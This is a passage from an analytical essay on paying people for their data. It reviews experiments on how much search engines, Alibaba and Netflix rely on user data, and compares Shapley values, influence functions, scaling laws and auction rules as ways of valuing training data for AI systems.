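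Some opponents of compulsory payment don't want stricter privacy laws either. Castro and McQuinn (2019), in *No, Internet Companies Shouldn't Have to Pay You for Your Data*, think adults should decide whether to trade data for free services. Their position is less persuasive because one person's data can also reveal things about other people. People also need real alternatives to choose from, and IAPP's *Why placing a price tag on personal data may harm consumer privacy* argues that consumers have little choice when competing companies offer similar privacy terms.

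### Articles that people want strangers to read

The privacy argument hardly applies to public writing. A Wikipedia editor who explains how suspension bridges work wants strangers to read the explanation, and it reveals almost nothing about her. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues limit their claim to personal data for a similar reason. Even under a very strict privacy law, a developer could train on the article without paying anyone.

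The boundary isn't always clear. The editor's contribution history shows what interests her and when she is awake. A forum post about a miscarriage is personal even though its writer chose to publish it. People also mix the two kinds of data in chats with AI models, pasting in a work report and then asking about chest pains.

Strong privacy rules would mainly protect people's searches and private chats, and would do much less for an illustrator who is losing commissions. But the warning about small payments applies to her too, because a payment of €10 a year could make it harder for her to stop developers from training on her pictures. Mensch's levy would have this effect, since developers who paid it would no longer be liable for training on work she had put online.

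## How much intelligent systems depend on user data

If a developer could sell the same product without any illustrators' pictures, an illustrator could expect little from it for hers. Every argument about what users deserve therefore assumes something about how much these systems need their data. Researchers can test this by removing or adding user data and measuring how the system changes. Removing all data of one kind tests its total value, while removing a little, or adding more to a large stock, tests something closer to its marginal value.

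### Google without Wikipedia

McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, studied how well Google works when it can't show anything from Wikipedia. They recruited 22 people at a university, mostly science, engineering and medical students, who used a browser extension for two to three weeks. In some search sessions, chosen at random, the extension deleted every Wikipedia link and any other text on the results page that might have come from Wikipedia. Participants knew that the extension recorded their searches, but not that it removed anything.

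When Google returned a Wikipedia link, people clicked on a result in 26.1% of searches if they could see the link, but in only 14.0% if the extension hid it. Search companies treat this click-through rate as a sign of whether their results are useful. For comparison, McMahon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a deliberately worse ranking method reduced the rate by only 1%.

With so few participants, one or two keen Wikipedia readers could strongly affect the result. The researchers' estimates imply that hiding the links cut the odds of a click by 55%, but by only 32% once they allowed for differences between participants. The smaller effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). Wikipedia material appeared in 28% of searches, so twelve fewer clicks per hundred affected searches comes to about three fewer per hundred searches overall.

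The extension didn't replace the missing links, whereas Google would. Suppose a government page moved up to replace the Wikipedia article on the minimum wage, and eight of the twelve people who had stopped clicking found it just as useful. Google would then lose four clicks instead of twelve. But Google also uses Wikipedia to help rank other websites, and a browser extension can't remove that influence.

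Whatever its exact size, this is the total value to Google of Wikipedia's links, at least in the short run. It is almost no help in estimating the value of one editor, because someone else would probably have written that editor's paragraphs.

### The searches that earn the most

Two years later, Vincent and colleagues looked at how often Google shows Wikipedia. They chose six types of search that many people made, that advertisers paid a lot for, or whose answers could affect people's lives. Each type contained 10 to 20 searches. They then picked 40 American counties at random, giving more weight to those with larger populations. In January 2018 their software ran every search as if from these counties and saved the first page of results.

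| Type of search | Pages with a Wikipedia link | Pages with one in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics | 90% | 51% |
| Trending | 81% | 50% |
| Most popular | 77% | 28% |
| Medical | 45% | 15% |
| Insurance | 29% | 8% |
| Loans | 25% | 0% |

Wikipedia appeared more often on average than any other website, but it appeared least often in searches where Google could earn the most from a click. Advertisers were bidding up to $514 a click for insurance searches and $259 for loans, and on those pages companies such as Progressive and Wells Fargo appeared more often than Wikipedia. Google's income may therefore depend less on Wikipedia than its usefulness does. But income and usefulness are hard to separate, because someone who gets good answers about history is more likely to use the same search engine to look for a loan.

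The audit also found that Google's results often linked to Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, but when the researchers checked all 345 different social media results, 95% were not the work of ordinary users. Official company accounts had produced 73% of them and official political accounts another 14%. Counting every tweet as user data would have made Twitter users seem almost as important to Google as Wikipedia editors.

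However, the sites they checked did not include discussion forums such as Reddit, so the 95% doesn't apply to the dishwasher post. Google has since agreed to pay for Reddit's archive, which suggests it values forum posts more than one would expect from an audit of tweets.

### Answers that replace the link

Both studies describe an older kind of search results page. In *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, Vincent and Hecht had already changed their method to measure where each link appeared on the screen, because results pages were no longer "just ten blue links". Google now often puts an AI-written summary above the links, and many people ask a chatbot without seeing a results page.

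McMahon and colleagues had studied an early version of this change. In a second experiment, 224 people recruited on Mechanical Turk used Google to answer set questions. For some of them, the extension removed the boxes in which Google displayed facts and summaries taken from Wikipedia, but left the ordinary links. The boxes almost halved the share of searches that led to a Wikipedia visit, from 20.5% to 11.1%. When asked where the information came from, people credited Google in 52% of answers with the boxes present and 9% without them.

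Wikipedia needs those visits because its editors and donors come from its readers. In the first experiment, 84.5% of visits to Wikipedia came through Google. Google was therefore giving Wikipedia something valuable in return for its articles, as defenders of the barter would say, but it sent fewer visits as it displayed more of the content itself. Publishers now complain that AI summaries reduce their visits in the same way. Google replies that the summaries lead people to search more and that people follow the links in them.

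Counting links is a poor way to measure how much a system depends on Wikipedia or Reddit when the system can use their content without linking to it. A chatbot may have learned from an article in training, looked it up while answering, or both. To repeat the 2017 experiment on a chatbot, researchers would have to remove Wikipedia from both its training data and its search results, and only the developer can do that.

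### Recommendations without personal data

Behavioural data is even harder for outsiders to study because companies keep it to themselves. The largest experiment took place inside Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), Tianshu Sun and co-authors compared 555,800 customers on one day in summer 2019. The homepage could use age, sex, past browsing and purchases to recommend products to a random half of the customers, but only information about products and sellers for the rest.

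Without personal data, the homepage mostly showed everyone the same popular products. The number of different products it recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches. Customers clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw instead of 4.5%, and the value of sales fell by 81%. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales and leading sellers lost 79%.

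The 81% fall covers only purchases made through Alibaba's homepage recommendations. USC Marshall's summary for general readers, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), describes it as a fall in purchases, which makes it sound as if Alibaba would lose four-fifths of its business. Many customers who didn't see what they wanted searched for it instead. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, examined the same experiment and found that extra sales through search made up for 52.8% of the loss.

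Their figures allow a rough estimate of the overall effect:

| Average sales per customer | With personal data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage recommendations | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| Search (estimated) | 9.13 | 9.71 |
| Both together | 10.49 | 9.97 |

Yuan and colleagues report that sales through search rose by 0.584 per customer, or 6.4%, which implies that they started at about 9.13. On this estimate, withholding personal data reduced sales through the two channels by about 5%. That is a large sum for a company of Alibaba's size, but far less than 81%. The experiment lasted only a day. Over a longer period, Alibaba might have redesigned the homepage, and some customers might have gone elsewhere.

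The 5% reflects only part of the value of user data to Alibaba. The experiment removed each person's own history from the recommendations that person saw, but the homepage still showed popular products based on what other customers had searched for and bought.

One person's data has surprisingly large marginal value when it is used to sell things to that person, because it is hard to replace. Ten people can explain the same dishwasher repair, but Alibaba can't learn from anyone else's records that a particular customer bought a tent last week and might want a sleeping bag. The customer also benefits, because she finds the sleeping bag sooner. If she withholds her history, her own recommendations get worse and other people's hardly change.

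An estimate for Netflix separates the contribution of user data from that of some of the engineering. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), whose authors include Netflix staff, uses viewing records to predict what would happen if the company replaced its recommender. Viewing would fall by 12% if everyone were shown the most popular titles, but by only 4% if Netflix used a simple, long-established method of matching people with titles. Basic personalisation therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain over showing everyone the most popular titles, and Netflix's more advanced system accounts for the other third. These figures come from a statistical model, not from an experiment that withheld the data.

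### What more clicks add to a search engine

Search engines also learn from clicks. If most people who type "jaguar top speed" choose the third result, the search engine can move it to the top. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, to find out how much this helps (*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, 2025). In April 2020 Cliqz produced results for 5,000 searches using all its click records, then 90% of them, and so on down to 0.1%, without changing anything else. If ten past users had clicked on a page, the version with half the data counted five clicks, and the version with 1% counted none. People who didn't know where the results came from then rated a sample of them.

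For popular searches, the results improved until Cliqz was using about 20% of its records, then hardly improved further. The company could have lost four-fifths of the clicks on those searches without users noticing, although losing nearly all of them would have made the results worse. The clicks therefore had substantial total value but a marginal value close to zero, as with the ten dishwasher posts.

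For rare searches, Cliqz's results were worse and were still improving when it had used all its data. Cliqz's users made each of these searches only about once a week, but together the searches made up 74% of all traffic. Google, with far more data, did almost as well on rare searches as on popular ones. Klein and colleagues can't say whether Cliqz would have matched Google if it had had the same data, because Google may also have a better method for handling rare searches.

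Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied a much larger search engine and found a smaller benefit. They followed 43,991 searches that nobody had made on Microsoft's Bing in the previous year and measured how the results improved as more people made them. People who search for a news event early may be keener to click than later searchers, so the researchers counted only the improvement from changes in Bing's top result.

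Google has about 90% of the search market. By one estimate, access to its data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click on the top result by 1.3 percentage points, from 23.5% to 24.8%.

The same estimates give a larger figure for the clicks Bing already has. If nobody had made a search before, the model puts the rate at 18.1%. Earlier searches for the same thing therefore account for about 5.4 points of the present 23.5, or nearly a quarter of the clicks. Google's records would add much less than Bing's own records already do because each doubling of the data brings roughly the same improvement, about half a point. In simplified form,

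click-through rate = a + b × ln(n)

where n is the number of times people have made the search, a is the rate at the start, and b is about 0.7 percentage points. After 5,000 searches the rate has gone up by about 6 points. The next search adds only b/n, or 0.00014 points. If every one of the 5,000 earned that amount, they would together be credited with

n × b/n = b = 0.7 points

which is about 12% of the improvement they produced. The credit for all the searches stays at 0.7 points however many people take part, while the improvement keeps growing. If Bing's income rose in step with its clicks, a market that paid each person their marginal value would leave Bing with most of the gain from their searches, even with plenty of rivals bidding. Someone who thinks payment should reflect total value would call that underpayment.

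### Why one study finds 81% and another finds 1.3 points

| Study | What the system lost or gained | What it still had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahon and colleagues | Lost all Wikipedia material on the page | Every other website | Clicks fell from 26.1% to 14.0% of affected searches |
| Sun and co-authors | Lost the customer's own data | Popularity, based on everyone's behaviour | Homepage sales fell by 81%, and sales including search by about 5% |
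| Klein and colleagues, popular searches | Lost 80% of click records | The other 20% | Almost no change |
| Klein and colleagues, rare searches | Lost 80% of click records | The other 20% | Clearly worse results |
| Allcott and colleagues | Gained Google's records | All of Bing's own | Clicks on the top result rose from 23.5% to 24.8% |

Most of the difference comes from how much data was left. Alibaba's homepage had no other information about the customer, while Bing already had an enormous collection of clicks. A company that wants to play down what it owes users can quote the effect of adding data to a large stock, while a campaigner can quote the effect of removing a whole category, and both numbers may be accurate.

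The results also depend on what each study measured. The 81% figure covers one part of one shopping app, and shoppers who left that part often bought similar products in another part. Klein and colleagues asked people to judge the quality of several results together, whereas Allcott and colleagues counted clicks on the top result.

A small search engine such as Cliqz might receive a search once a week that Google receives every few minutes. Searches made fewer than 100 times in a year accounted for 38.7% of all searches on Bing. Klein and colleagues classed about twice that share as rare on Cliqz, though the two definitions differ. The same click is therefore worth more to a small company than to a large one. Klein and colleagues also describe a trial by Lei, Chen and Sen in which a smaller Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's search suggestions. Clicks on its own suggestions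 fell by 4.6%, even though it kept its own data and could adjust to the loss.

Better results don't necessarily bring in more money, either. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These people noticed that the results were worse, but the share who used Bing showed no statistically significant drop. The estimate was imprecise, and the true drop could have been as large as 9 percentage points. The court that ruled Google a monopolist cited internal experiments showing that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

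A European rule requires the largest search engines to share search data with rivals. Klein and colleagues support sharing because it would help small search engines with rare searches, though they doubt it would be enough to restore competition. Allcott and colleagues predict that giving Bing all of Google's data would leave Google's market share at 88.9%, mainly because most people would never find out that Bing had improved. They call this part of their work speculative. Their prediction is also about Bing, which had less to gain than a small search engine like Cliqz because it already had far more data.

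A weak link between quality and revenue complicates the argument about fairness. If Google can get worse without losing customers, its users' clicks may earn Google less than they are worth to the people who get better answers. The clicks would then look more like a contribution to other users than to Google's profits. But Google may be able to neglect quality only because it faces so little competition, in which case the clicks' low value to Google is partly a result of its own dominance.

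### Written text and chatbot conversations

A language model learns by predicting words that people have written, so without human writing it would have no language to use. All of that writing together is therefore worth almost as much to a developer as the whole model, although any one author's work may make no noticeable difference to the model.

Developers can more easily do without users' conversations with a finished chatbot. Claude had become a serious rival to ChatGPT before Anthropic opened consumers' chats to training in 2025, so a developer could evidently build a strong model without many of its customers' conversations. The comparison is rough, because the two companies differed in many other ways. Anthropic's decision to ask for the chats, despite some damage to its reputation for privacy, also suggests that it expected them to help.

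The value of the chats also depends on what a developer could use instead. In programming and mathematics, a model can attempt the same problem many times while a computer checks which answers are right, so users don't have to rate them. Developers can also have one model write practice material for another, known as synthetic data, or hire specialists, as Mercor's customers do.

Each alternative to user data limits how much a developer would lose without that data. Suppose people's corrections to a chatbot's legal answers bring in an extra $50 million a year, and the developer could pay lawyers $10 million for equally good corrections. If users stopped correcting the chatbot, the developer would hire the lawyers and lose $10 million, not $50 million. If synthetic data could replace the corrections for $1 million, the loss would fall to $1 million, even though the users' corrections were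 as useful as before.

A model's improvement after training on user data is weak evidence that it depends on that data, unless the result is compared with training on other data. In a hypothetical test of three copies of a coding assistant, the first gets no further training and solves 60% of a set of problems. The second trains on suggestions that users accepted or rejected and solves 66%. The third trains for just as long on synthetic problems and solves 65%. The developer could truthfully report that user feedback raised the score by six points, but would lose only one point by using synthetic problems instead.

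Some of what users provide is harder to imitate. A lawyer can write a model answer to a tenant's question about a lease, but only the tenant knows whether it got the landlord to back down. Unusual requests may matter most. If chats are like searches, a developer soon has more than enough examples of common requests, such as those for a cover letter, but keeps learning from rare ones. This is a guess based on Cliqz, and a language model may need fewer examples because it can apply what it learned from one question to another worded quite differently.

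Synthetic data doesn't remove the dependence on people's writing, because the model that produces it learned from that writing. A developer that stopped collecting forum posts would still benefit from those it had already used, so people who stop contributing can withhold only what they haven't yet written. Withholding new writing matters most for subjects that change. For example, old posts can still help a chatbot explain how to repair old dishwashers, but somebody has to take apart a new dishwasher before a chatbot can explain how to stop it leaking.

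## Whether each contribution can be measured

A developer could pay a flat fee to someone who takes apart a new dishwasher and writes a post about it. Paying for what the post adds is harder, because the developer would have to know how much worse its system would be without the post, and that depends on what everyone else has written.

### Two ways to divide $100

Suppose three people can supply data to a developer. A and B hold identical data, and C holds something different. The developer earns $60 if it has data only from A, B or both, $30 if it has only C's data, and $100 if it has C's data and data from at least one of the others.

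Leave-one-out pays each person their marginal value. If A withdraws, the developer still has B's identical data and still earns $100, so A gets nothing. B gets nothing for the same reason. If C withdraws, income falls to $60, so C gets $40. Nobody receives the other $60, even though the developer needed data from either A or B to earn it.

The Shapley value divides the whole $100 among the three people. It credits each person with the increase in income when they join, averaged over all six orders in which the three could join one at a time.

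| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| C, A, B | $70 | $0 | $30 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $70 | $30 |
| Average | $31.70 | $31.70 | $36.70 |

A and B now get something because each of them arrives before the other in half of the orders. In general, if V(S) is the income from a group S,

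Shapley value of i = the average of V(S with i) − V(S) over all orders

where S is everyone who arrived before i.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make this rule attractive. The rule pays out the full sum, gives equal contributors equal pay, and gives nothing to someone who never adds anything. If the data serves two tasks, the payments for each task add up to the payment for both. No other rule has all four properties.

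Equal pay for equal data also rewards copying. The ten people who explained the same dishwasher repair would get $100 each from a $1,000 fund. If one of them posted the explanation again under a second name, the fund would split into eleven shares of $90.91, and that person would collect two of them, or $181.82. With 90 false names, that person would collect $910, and the other nine would get $10 each.

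Copying also reduces the original author's payment. In the first example, A would have received $65 if B had never existed, but less than half of that if B had copied A's data. A scheme that pays by Shapley value therefore needs a way to establish who wrote something first and whether two accounts belong to the same person.

### A million models for twenty contributors

To calculate these payments, the developer has to know what it would earn with every possible group of contributors. Three people can form seven groups, twenty can form more than a million, and thirty can form more than a billion. To find out what one group's data is worth to an AI system, the developer has to train a model on it.

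In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to machine learning under the name Data Shapley. According to *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), Data Shapley measures how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. The method requires training many models, and most later research is on ways to train fewer.

One shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 orders and trains small "proxy" models in place of the full-sized one. With 20 sources of data, this requires training at most 1,280 small models instead of a million large ones.

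Sampling makes the payments less accurate. In the dishwasher example, a post earns its writer $1,000 in the orders where it comes first and nothing in the others. Over 64 random orders, each of the ten posts should come first about six times, but some might come first four times and others nine. The payments would typically differ from the correct $100 by about $37, so people who wrote the same thing would get quite different amounts.

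Another shortcut is to value groups of similar people. In *Valuating User Data in a Human-Centric Data Economy*, Paraschiv and Laoutaris (2019) simulated a film-streaming service that pays a fixed share of its revenue, such as 5% or 10%, to the users whose ratings train its recommender. They sorted users into clusters with similar ratings and calculated each cluster's Shapley value. They measured a user's contribution as the number of good recommendations that the user's ratings made possible.

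Some users turned out to be four times as valuable as others. The most valuable mainly rated popular films, which they scored highly, and gave low scores to unpopular ones. Users who gave high scores to obscure films were the least valuable. If the service announced this, people would have a reason to give high scores to popular films they disliked. A service that wanted to help people discover obscure films might use a different measure that reversed this ranking and the payments based on it. Paraschiv and Laoutaris accept that the value of data depends on its use.

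Estimates are also hard to check. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) divides the revenue from a simple statistical model among five imaginary sellers, who together hold 10,000 records from a standard dataset about people's incomes. Its new method uses an eighth of the computing that an established method needs, and produces payments that correlate at 0.94 with the benchmark. But the benchmark is leave-one-out, so in the first example, a method that paid A and B nothing would match it perfectly.

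### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one training example without training the model again. Training adjusts a model's internal settings until its average error is as low as it can get. Each example pulls the settings in its own direction, and at the end the pulls cancel out. If one example disappears, the settings move a little. The estimated increase in the model's error on some test question is

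(1/n) × g(test) × H⁻¹ × g(example)

n is the number of examples, and g is the direction and strength of the change that a question or example would make to the settings. H measures how firmly the data as a whole fixes those settings. If the example and the test question would change the settings in the same direction, the example was helping.

The simplest model has one setting, such as the average height of ten people. Suppose the average is 170 cm and one of the ten is 190 cm tall. H is 1, so the method predicts that removing the tall person will lower the average by a tenth of the 20 cm difference, to 168 cm. The actual new average is 167.8 cm.

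The calculation is much harder for a model with a billion settings, because H would have a billion rows and a billion columns. Researchers therefore have to use a simplified version. Training a large model also usually stops before the pulls cancel out, which makes the formula less accurate. And because influence functions approximate leave-one-out, anyone whose contribution was easy to replace would be paid very little even if the estimate were perfect.

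*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) describes the problem of tracing a language model's output to its sources as "still largely unsolved". The problem is harder for outsiders because companies do not disclose what they trained on. Some methods look for training text that resembles the output, but a resemblance does not show that the model learned from that text. For example, a sentence about grass being green would match thousands of pages.

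The legal scholar Matthew Sag concludes that a licensing body for language models could not tie payments to use, because there is no reliable way to tell which works influenced an output. He compares such a body to a tax.

Contributions are easier to measure when a chatbot looks up documents while it answers. If it finds five articles, a developer can, without any further training, run the question again with each of the 32 possible selections of those articles, including none, and compare the answers. But this measures only what the articles added on that occasion. If the model had already learned the same facts from one of them in training, removing that article would make little difference.

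### Pricing kinds of data instead of single items

According to RadicalxChange, AI companies have argued that they shouldn't pay for data because calculating a Shapley value or an influence score for each item would cost more than the item is worth.

Weyl and Castro Fernandez agree that existing valuation techniques are impractical, but think a workable market doesn't need them. They would value kinds of data, such as journalism or social media comments, using two things developers already work out whenever they train a model.

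One possible measure of data's value is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer blends different kinds of text. A mixture might be 10% journalism, 30% encyclopedias and 60% forum posts. Weyl and Castro Fernandez think these weights show how valuable each kind is relative to the others.

The other is the scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how a model improves with more data and computing. A common form is

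error = E + A / M^α + B / D^β

where M is the size of the model and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. E is the error that would remain however large the model and however much text it had. Weyl and Castro Fernandez would use such laws, together with economic theory, to estimate what share of a model's value comes from data.

For example, if a model is worth $1 billion and the scaling law attributes 20% of that to data, the data's share would be $200 million. Journalism, which makes up a tenth of the training mixture, would get $20 million.

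A scaling law predicts a model's error, though, so setting a payment also requires an estimate of how error affects income. Suppose that 1% more text would lower a model's error by 0.0003. If each fall of 0.01 raises the developer's income by 10%, then 1% more text raises income by 0.3%. Under the competitive-market rule given earlier, data should then receive 30% of the income. If each fall of 0.01 raises income by only 1%, data should receive 3%. For a developer with $10 billion of income, the same scaling law could justify paying $3 billion or $300 million, depending on how much more customers will pay for a slightly better model.

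The formula also counts every word as equally useful. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of using scaling laws to value data, since they account for a dataset's size but not for what is unusual about its contents. Some newer laws include the mixture of data. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes one version in which the mixture changes only the lowest error a model can reach, and another in which it also changes how quickly error falls as data is added. In both versions, the size of the fund would depend on the mixture, so a developer could not calculate the fund's size separately from the mixture.

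Oderinwale and Kazlauskas still list data's contribution to production as an open research problem.

### Whether a larger weight means more valuable data

A developer may use a lot of one kind of text because there is a lot of it. Suppose a developer needs 100 billion words to train a model. It can get 10 billion words of journalism, which adds $3 million to the model's value per billion words; 30 billion words from encyclopedias, which add $2 million per billion; and 60 billion words of forum posts, which add $1 million per billion. It can also get any amount of product descriptions, which add $500,000 per billion. The developer uses everything except the product descriptions and sets aside $30 million for the writers.

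| Way of dividing $30 million | Journalism | Encyclopedias | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weight in the mixture | $3 million | $9 million | $18 million |
| By value added | $6 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| By loss if product descriptions replaced it | $7.5 million | $13.5 million | $9 million |

Dividing the payment by weight pays the same for every word the developer used, although a word of journalism adds three times as much value as a word from a forum. The mixture shows that all three kinds of text are better than product descriptions, but not how much better.

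Experiments on real models suggest that this problem is common. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained hundreds of small language models on different mixtures of web pages from 24 topics. They estimated how much each topic contributed to the results and used the estimates to choose a mixture for a larger model. In the basic version of their method, the best mixture uses as much text as possible from the most useful topics and fills the rest with the next best. The limit for each topic depends on how much text exists and how often the developer is willing to repeat it. When a topic reaches its limit, its weight in the mixture therefore reflects its supply, and a separate number measures its value.

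For a test of everyday common sense, Baniecki and colleagues' method selected a mixture of health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. When they assumed that each extra page on a topic is worth less than the last, the mixture also included social life, fashion and beauty, games, and industrial topics. If people were paid according to their topic's weight in the mixture, those who write about fashion would be paid only under that assumption.

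Scarcity can also raise a weight. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that developers can usefully repeat scarce text 15 to 20 times when they mix it with other material. The best number of repetitions depends on the amount of scarce text, the size of the model and the available computing power. A rare language's weight could therefore change in next year's model even if nobody writes anything new in it.

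How much one kind of text helps a model also depends on the other text in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) finds that the best training mixture almost always differs from the mixture the developer wants the model to do well on. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, 2026) estimates how much more or less two kinds of text contribute together than separately. To check the estimates, Hamidieh and two co-authors trained models on the mixtures they expected to be best and worst, and the models' performance followed the predicted order. If computer code helps a model learn from mathematics textbooks, a single weight for each can't show who should get credit for the combination.

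Weyl and Castro Fernandez could base payments on contributions measured in experiments like these and ignore the weights. That would keep the most useful part of their idea, valuing a few hundred kinds of data instead of billions of items. But *LinMix* measures contributions against the average topic, so about half could be negative, and someone would have to choose a baseline before turning them into payments.

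A large developer can afford these experiments. Baniecki and colleagues trained 1,024 small models to compare 288 narrower categories. Estimated in the usual way, by multiplying model size by the amount of training text, this took nearly four times as much computing as training the final model, which was itself small. A leading company's model costs thousands of times more to train, so the same experiments would add a negligible amount to its cost.

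It's less certain that results from such small models would apply to leading ones. Baniecki and colleagues estimated contributions using models with 30 million parameters (internal settings), and those estimates ranked data mixtures almost correctly for models two and three times that size. But leading models are far larger, and *Data Mixture Optimization* warns that predictions from small experiments can be brittle.

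Even if a developer knew exactly how much each category of data was worth, it would still have to divide the money within that category. If food writing earned $10 million, the developer could pay by the word, but that would reward recipes with long personal introductions. Paying by number of readers would favour well-known sites whether or not their recipes helped the model. Developers also train on synthetic text, so anyone designing a payment scheme would have to decide whether that text's share should go to the developer or to the people whose writing trained the model that produced it.

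### Who counts as a contributor

Two reasonable versions of the Shapley value can give different results for the same contributions. *FedMark-FM* (2026) gives an example in which two people each supply documents that an AI system looks up, and a third supplies an add-on that helps the system use them. Either person's documents are worth 2 alone, and both sets together are worth 3. The add-on is worth nothing by itself but adds 3 when there are any documents, so all three contributions together are worth 6.

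The ordinary Shapley value divides the full 6 equally, giving each of the three people 2. The alternative in *FedMark-FM* counts only the orders in which the add-on arrives last, because the system uses it last. The document owners then get 1.5 each and the add-on's owner gets 3. *Rethinking Data Value* also argues for following the order of production, since nobody can refine data before someone has supplied it. But if data alone is worthless and the developer always arrives last, the developer gets everything under this approach.

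*AME* (2026) raises a different objection, that the Shapley value gives weak contributors to image generators credit they don't deserve because it counts the orders in which they join while the group is still small. A blurred photograph of a cat is useful if it's the only one. Once the developer has a thousand sharp ones, it adds nothing, but the Shapley value still credits its owner for the orders in which it came early.

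How people are grouped can matter even more. So far the ten dishwasher writers have shared the whole $1,000, but the developer contributed too, and it needs only one of their posts. If each writer counts separately, the developer gets credit for the $1,000 in every order except those where it comes first. Its share is ten-elevenths, or $909, and each writer gets $9.09. If the writers count as one group, there are two contributors who need each other, so the developer gets $500 and each writer gets $50.

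In the gardening forum, counting the members as one group gives them $30 each, less than the $37.50 they would get under the proportional rule. The company gets the other $70,000 of the $100,000, because it could have made $40,000 without them.

### What AI companies deserve

In *What Do AI Companies Deserve?*, a paper on taxing AI, Tom Mulligan uses the Shapley value to separate AI companies' contributions from the public's and judge how much of their income the companies deserve. Mulligan (2026) explains in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, a message announcing the paper, that the public supplied some of the training data and algorithms behind the companies' models. If people deserve income only for what they contribute, the companies deserve only part of theirs. Mulligan concludes that this part is "plausibly small".

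Suppose a model would be worthless if it lacked any one of three things: a company's computers and engineers, published research, or public data. Each one's Shapley value is then a third of the total. If the model makes $9 billion, the company deserves $3 billion.

This result depends heavily on how we count the public. If a million writers each count separately and the model needs every one of them, the company's share falls to almost nothing. If the writers are interchangeable and the model needs only one, the company's share rises to almost everything:

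| A company and n writers | Company's share |
|---|---|
| The model needs every writer | 1/(n + 1) |
| The model needs any one writer | n/(n + 1) |
| The writers count as one group | 1/2 |

Real training data falls between the cases in the first two rows, since a developer could do without any one author but not without all of them. The claim that a company deserves less than its whole income holds under any of these choices, but the claim that it deserves only a small part depends on counting contributors in a particular way, and that choice needs a justification.

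Some people would also deny that users deserve a share in proportion to their contribution. For example, a writer who happens to write in a rare language may have a much larger Shapley value than one who worked just as hard in English.

Mulligan's tax would depend on how capable an AI system is. Governments tax people's incomes because they can't observe ability directly, but taxing income gives people a reason to work less. Governments can measure an AI system's ability by testing it. If a system's score sets its tax bill at $1 billion, the company owes the same amount even if it serves another million customers, so the tax gives it no reason to run the system less.

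But Mulligan's model also reduces the profits of relatively capable systems to a common level. A company that expected the same profit as its rivals might not spend much on building a better system.

### A fair share can be a bad price

Even an accurate measure of what data contributed might be a poor guide to what a developer should pay for it. In *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy point out that the costs of supplying data differ from person to person and that the buyer doesn't know them. They show that payments based on leave-one-out or Data Shapley values give people no reason to report their costs truthfully and lead to an inefficient market.

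In the first example, suppose collecting the data would cost A $5 and B $20. Under leave-one-out, neither is paid, so both refuse, and the developer's income falls from $100 to $30. Under the Shapley value, each gets $31.70, so both accept. The developer then has two copies of the same data, and B has spent $20 on a copy the developer didn't need.

Fan and colleagues adapt two payment rules from auction theory, Myerson and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves. Under either rule, the developer would buy from A and pay $20, the most A could have asked without losing the sale to B. A gains nothing by exaggerating its cost, because B's cost sets the payment. This avoids the wasted work, but B gets nothing for data just as good as A's.

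In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, model a company that divides a fixed budget among people who choose whether to take part. In this model, payments based on the Shapley value sometimes lead to no stable outcome. One person joins, which lowers another's payment. That person then leaves, which makes someone else want to join, and so on.

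They get better results by paying people in proportion to their marginal value:

payment to i = budget × (V(S) − V(S without i)) / V(S)

where S is everyone who takes part. If an extra contribution adds less as the group grows, this rule always has a stable outcome. When each person's cost is small compared with the budget, the company gets at least about half the value it could have obtained if it had known everyone's costs.

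The rule is designed to attract useful data, but the result can look very unfair. If two of the dishwasher writers take part, each has a marginal value of zero and gets nothing, so one leaves. The remaining writer gets the entire budget, and nobody else wants to join because a second post would earn nothing.

These objections apply most clearly to data that people have not yet produced. Someone who answered a question on a forum in 2015 has already done the work, so it is too late for a payment rule to prevent wasted effort. Paying that person a share is purely a matter of fairness, unless sharing the post causes them some new harm, such as a loss of privacy or of future commissions.

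Valuation can also set prices well in some markets. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which developers buy data from paid annotators. If developers pay too little, the best annotators leave and the data gets worse. The researchers tested prices based on each dataset's measured contribution by training open language models on mathematics, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning. Sellers earned more, and buyers got better performance per dollar. But the annotators had some power over the price because they could stop work, and a developer has much less reason to worry that people will stop searching the web.

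### Unpaid contributions in national accounts

Governments want GDP to include the data that companies collect, but most of this data is never sold, so it has no price. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, therefore values the data a company produces for itself at the cost of producing it.

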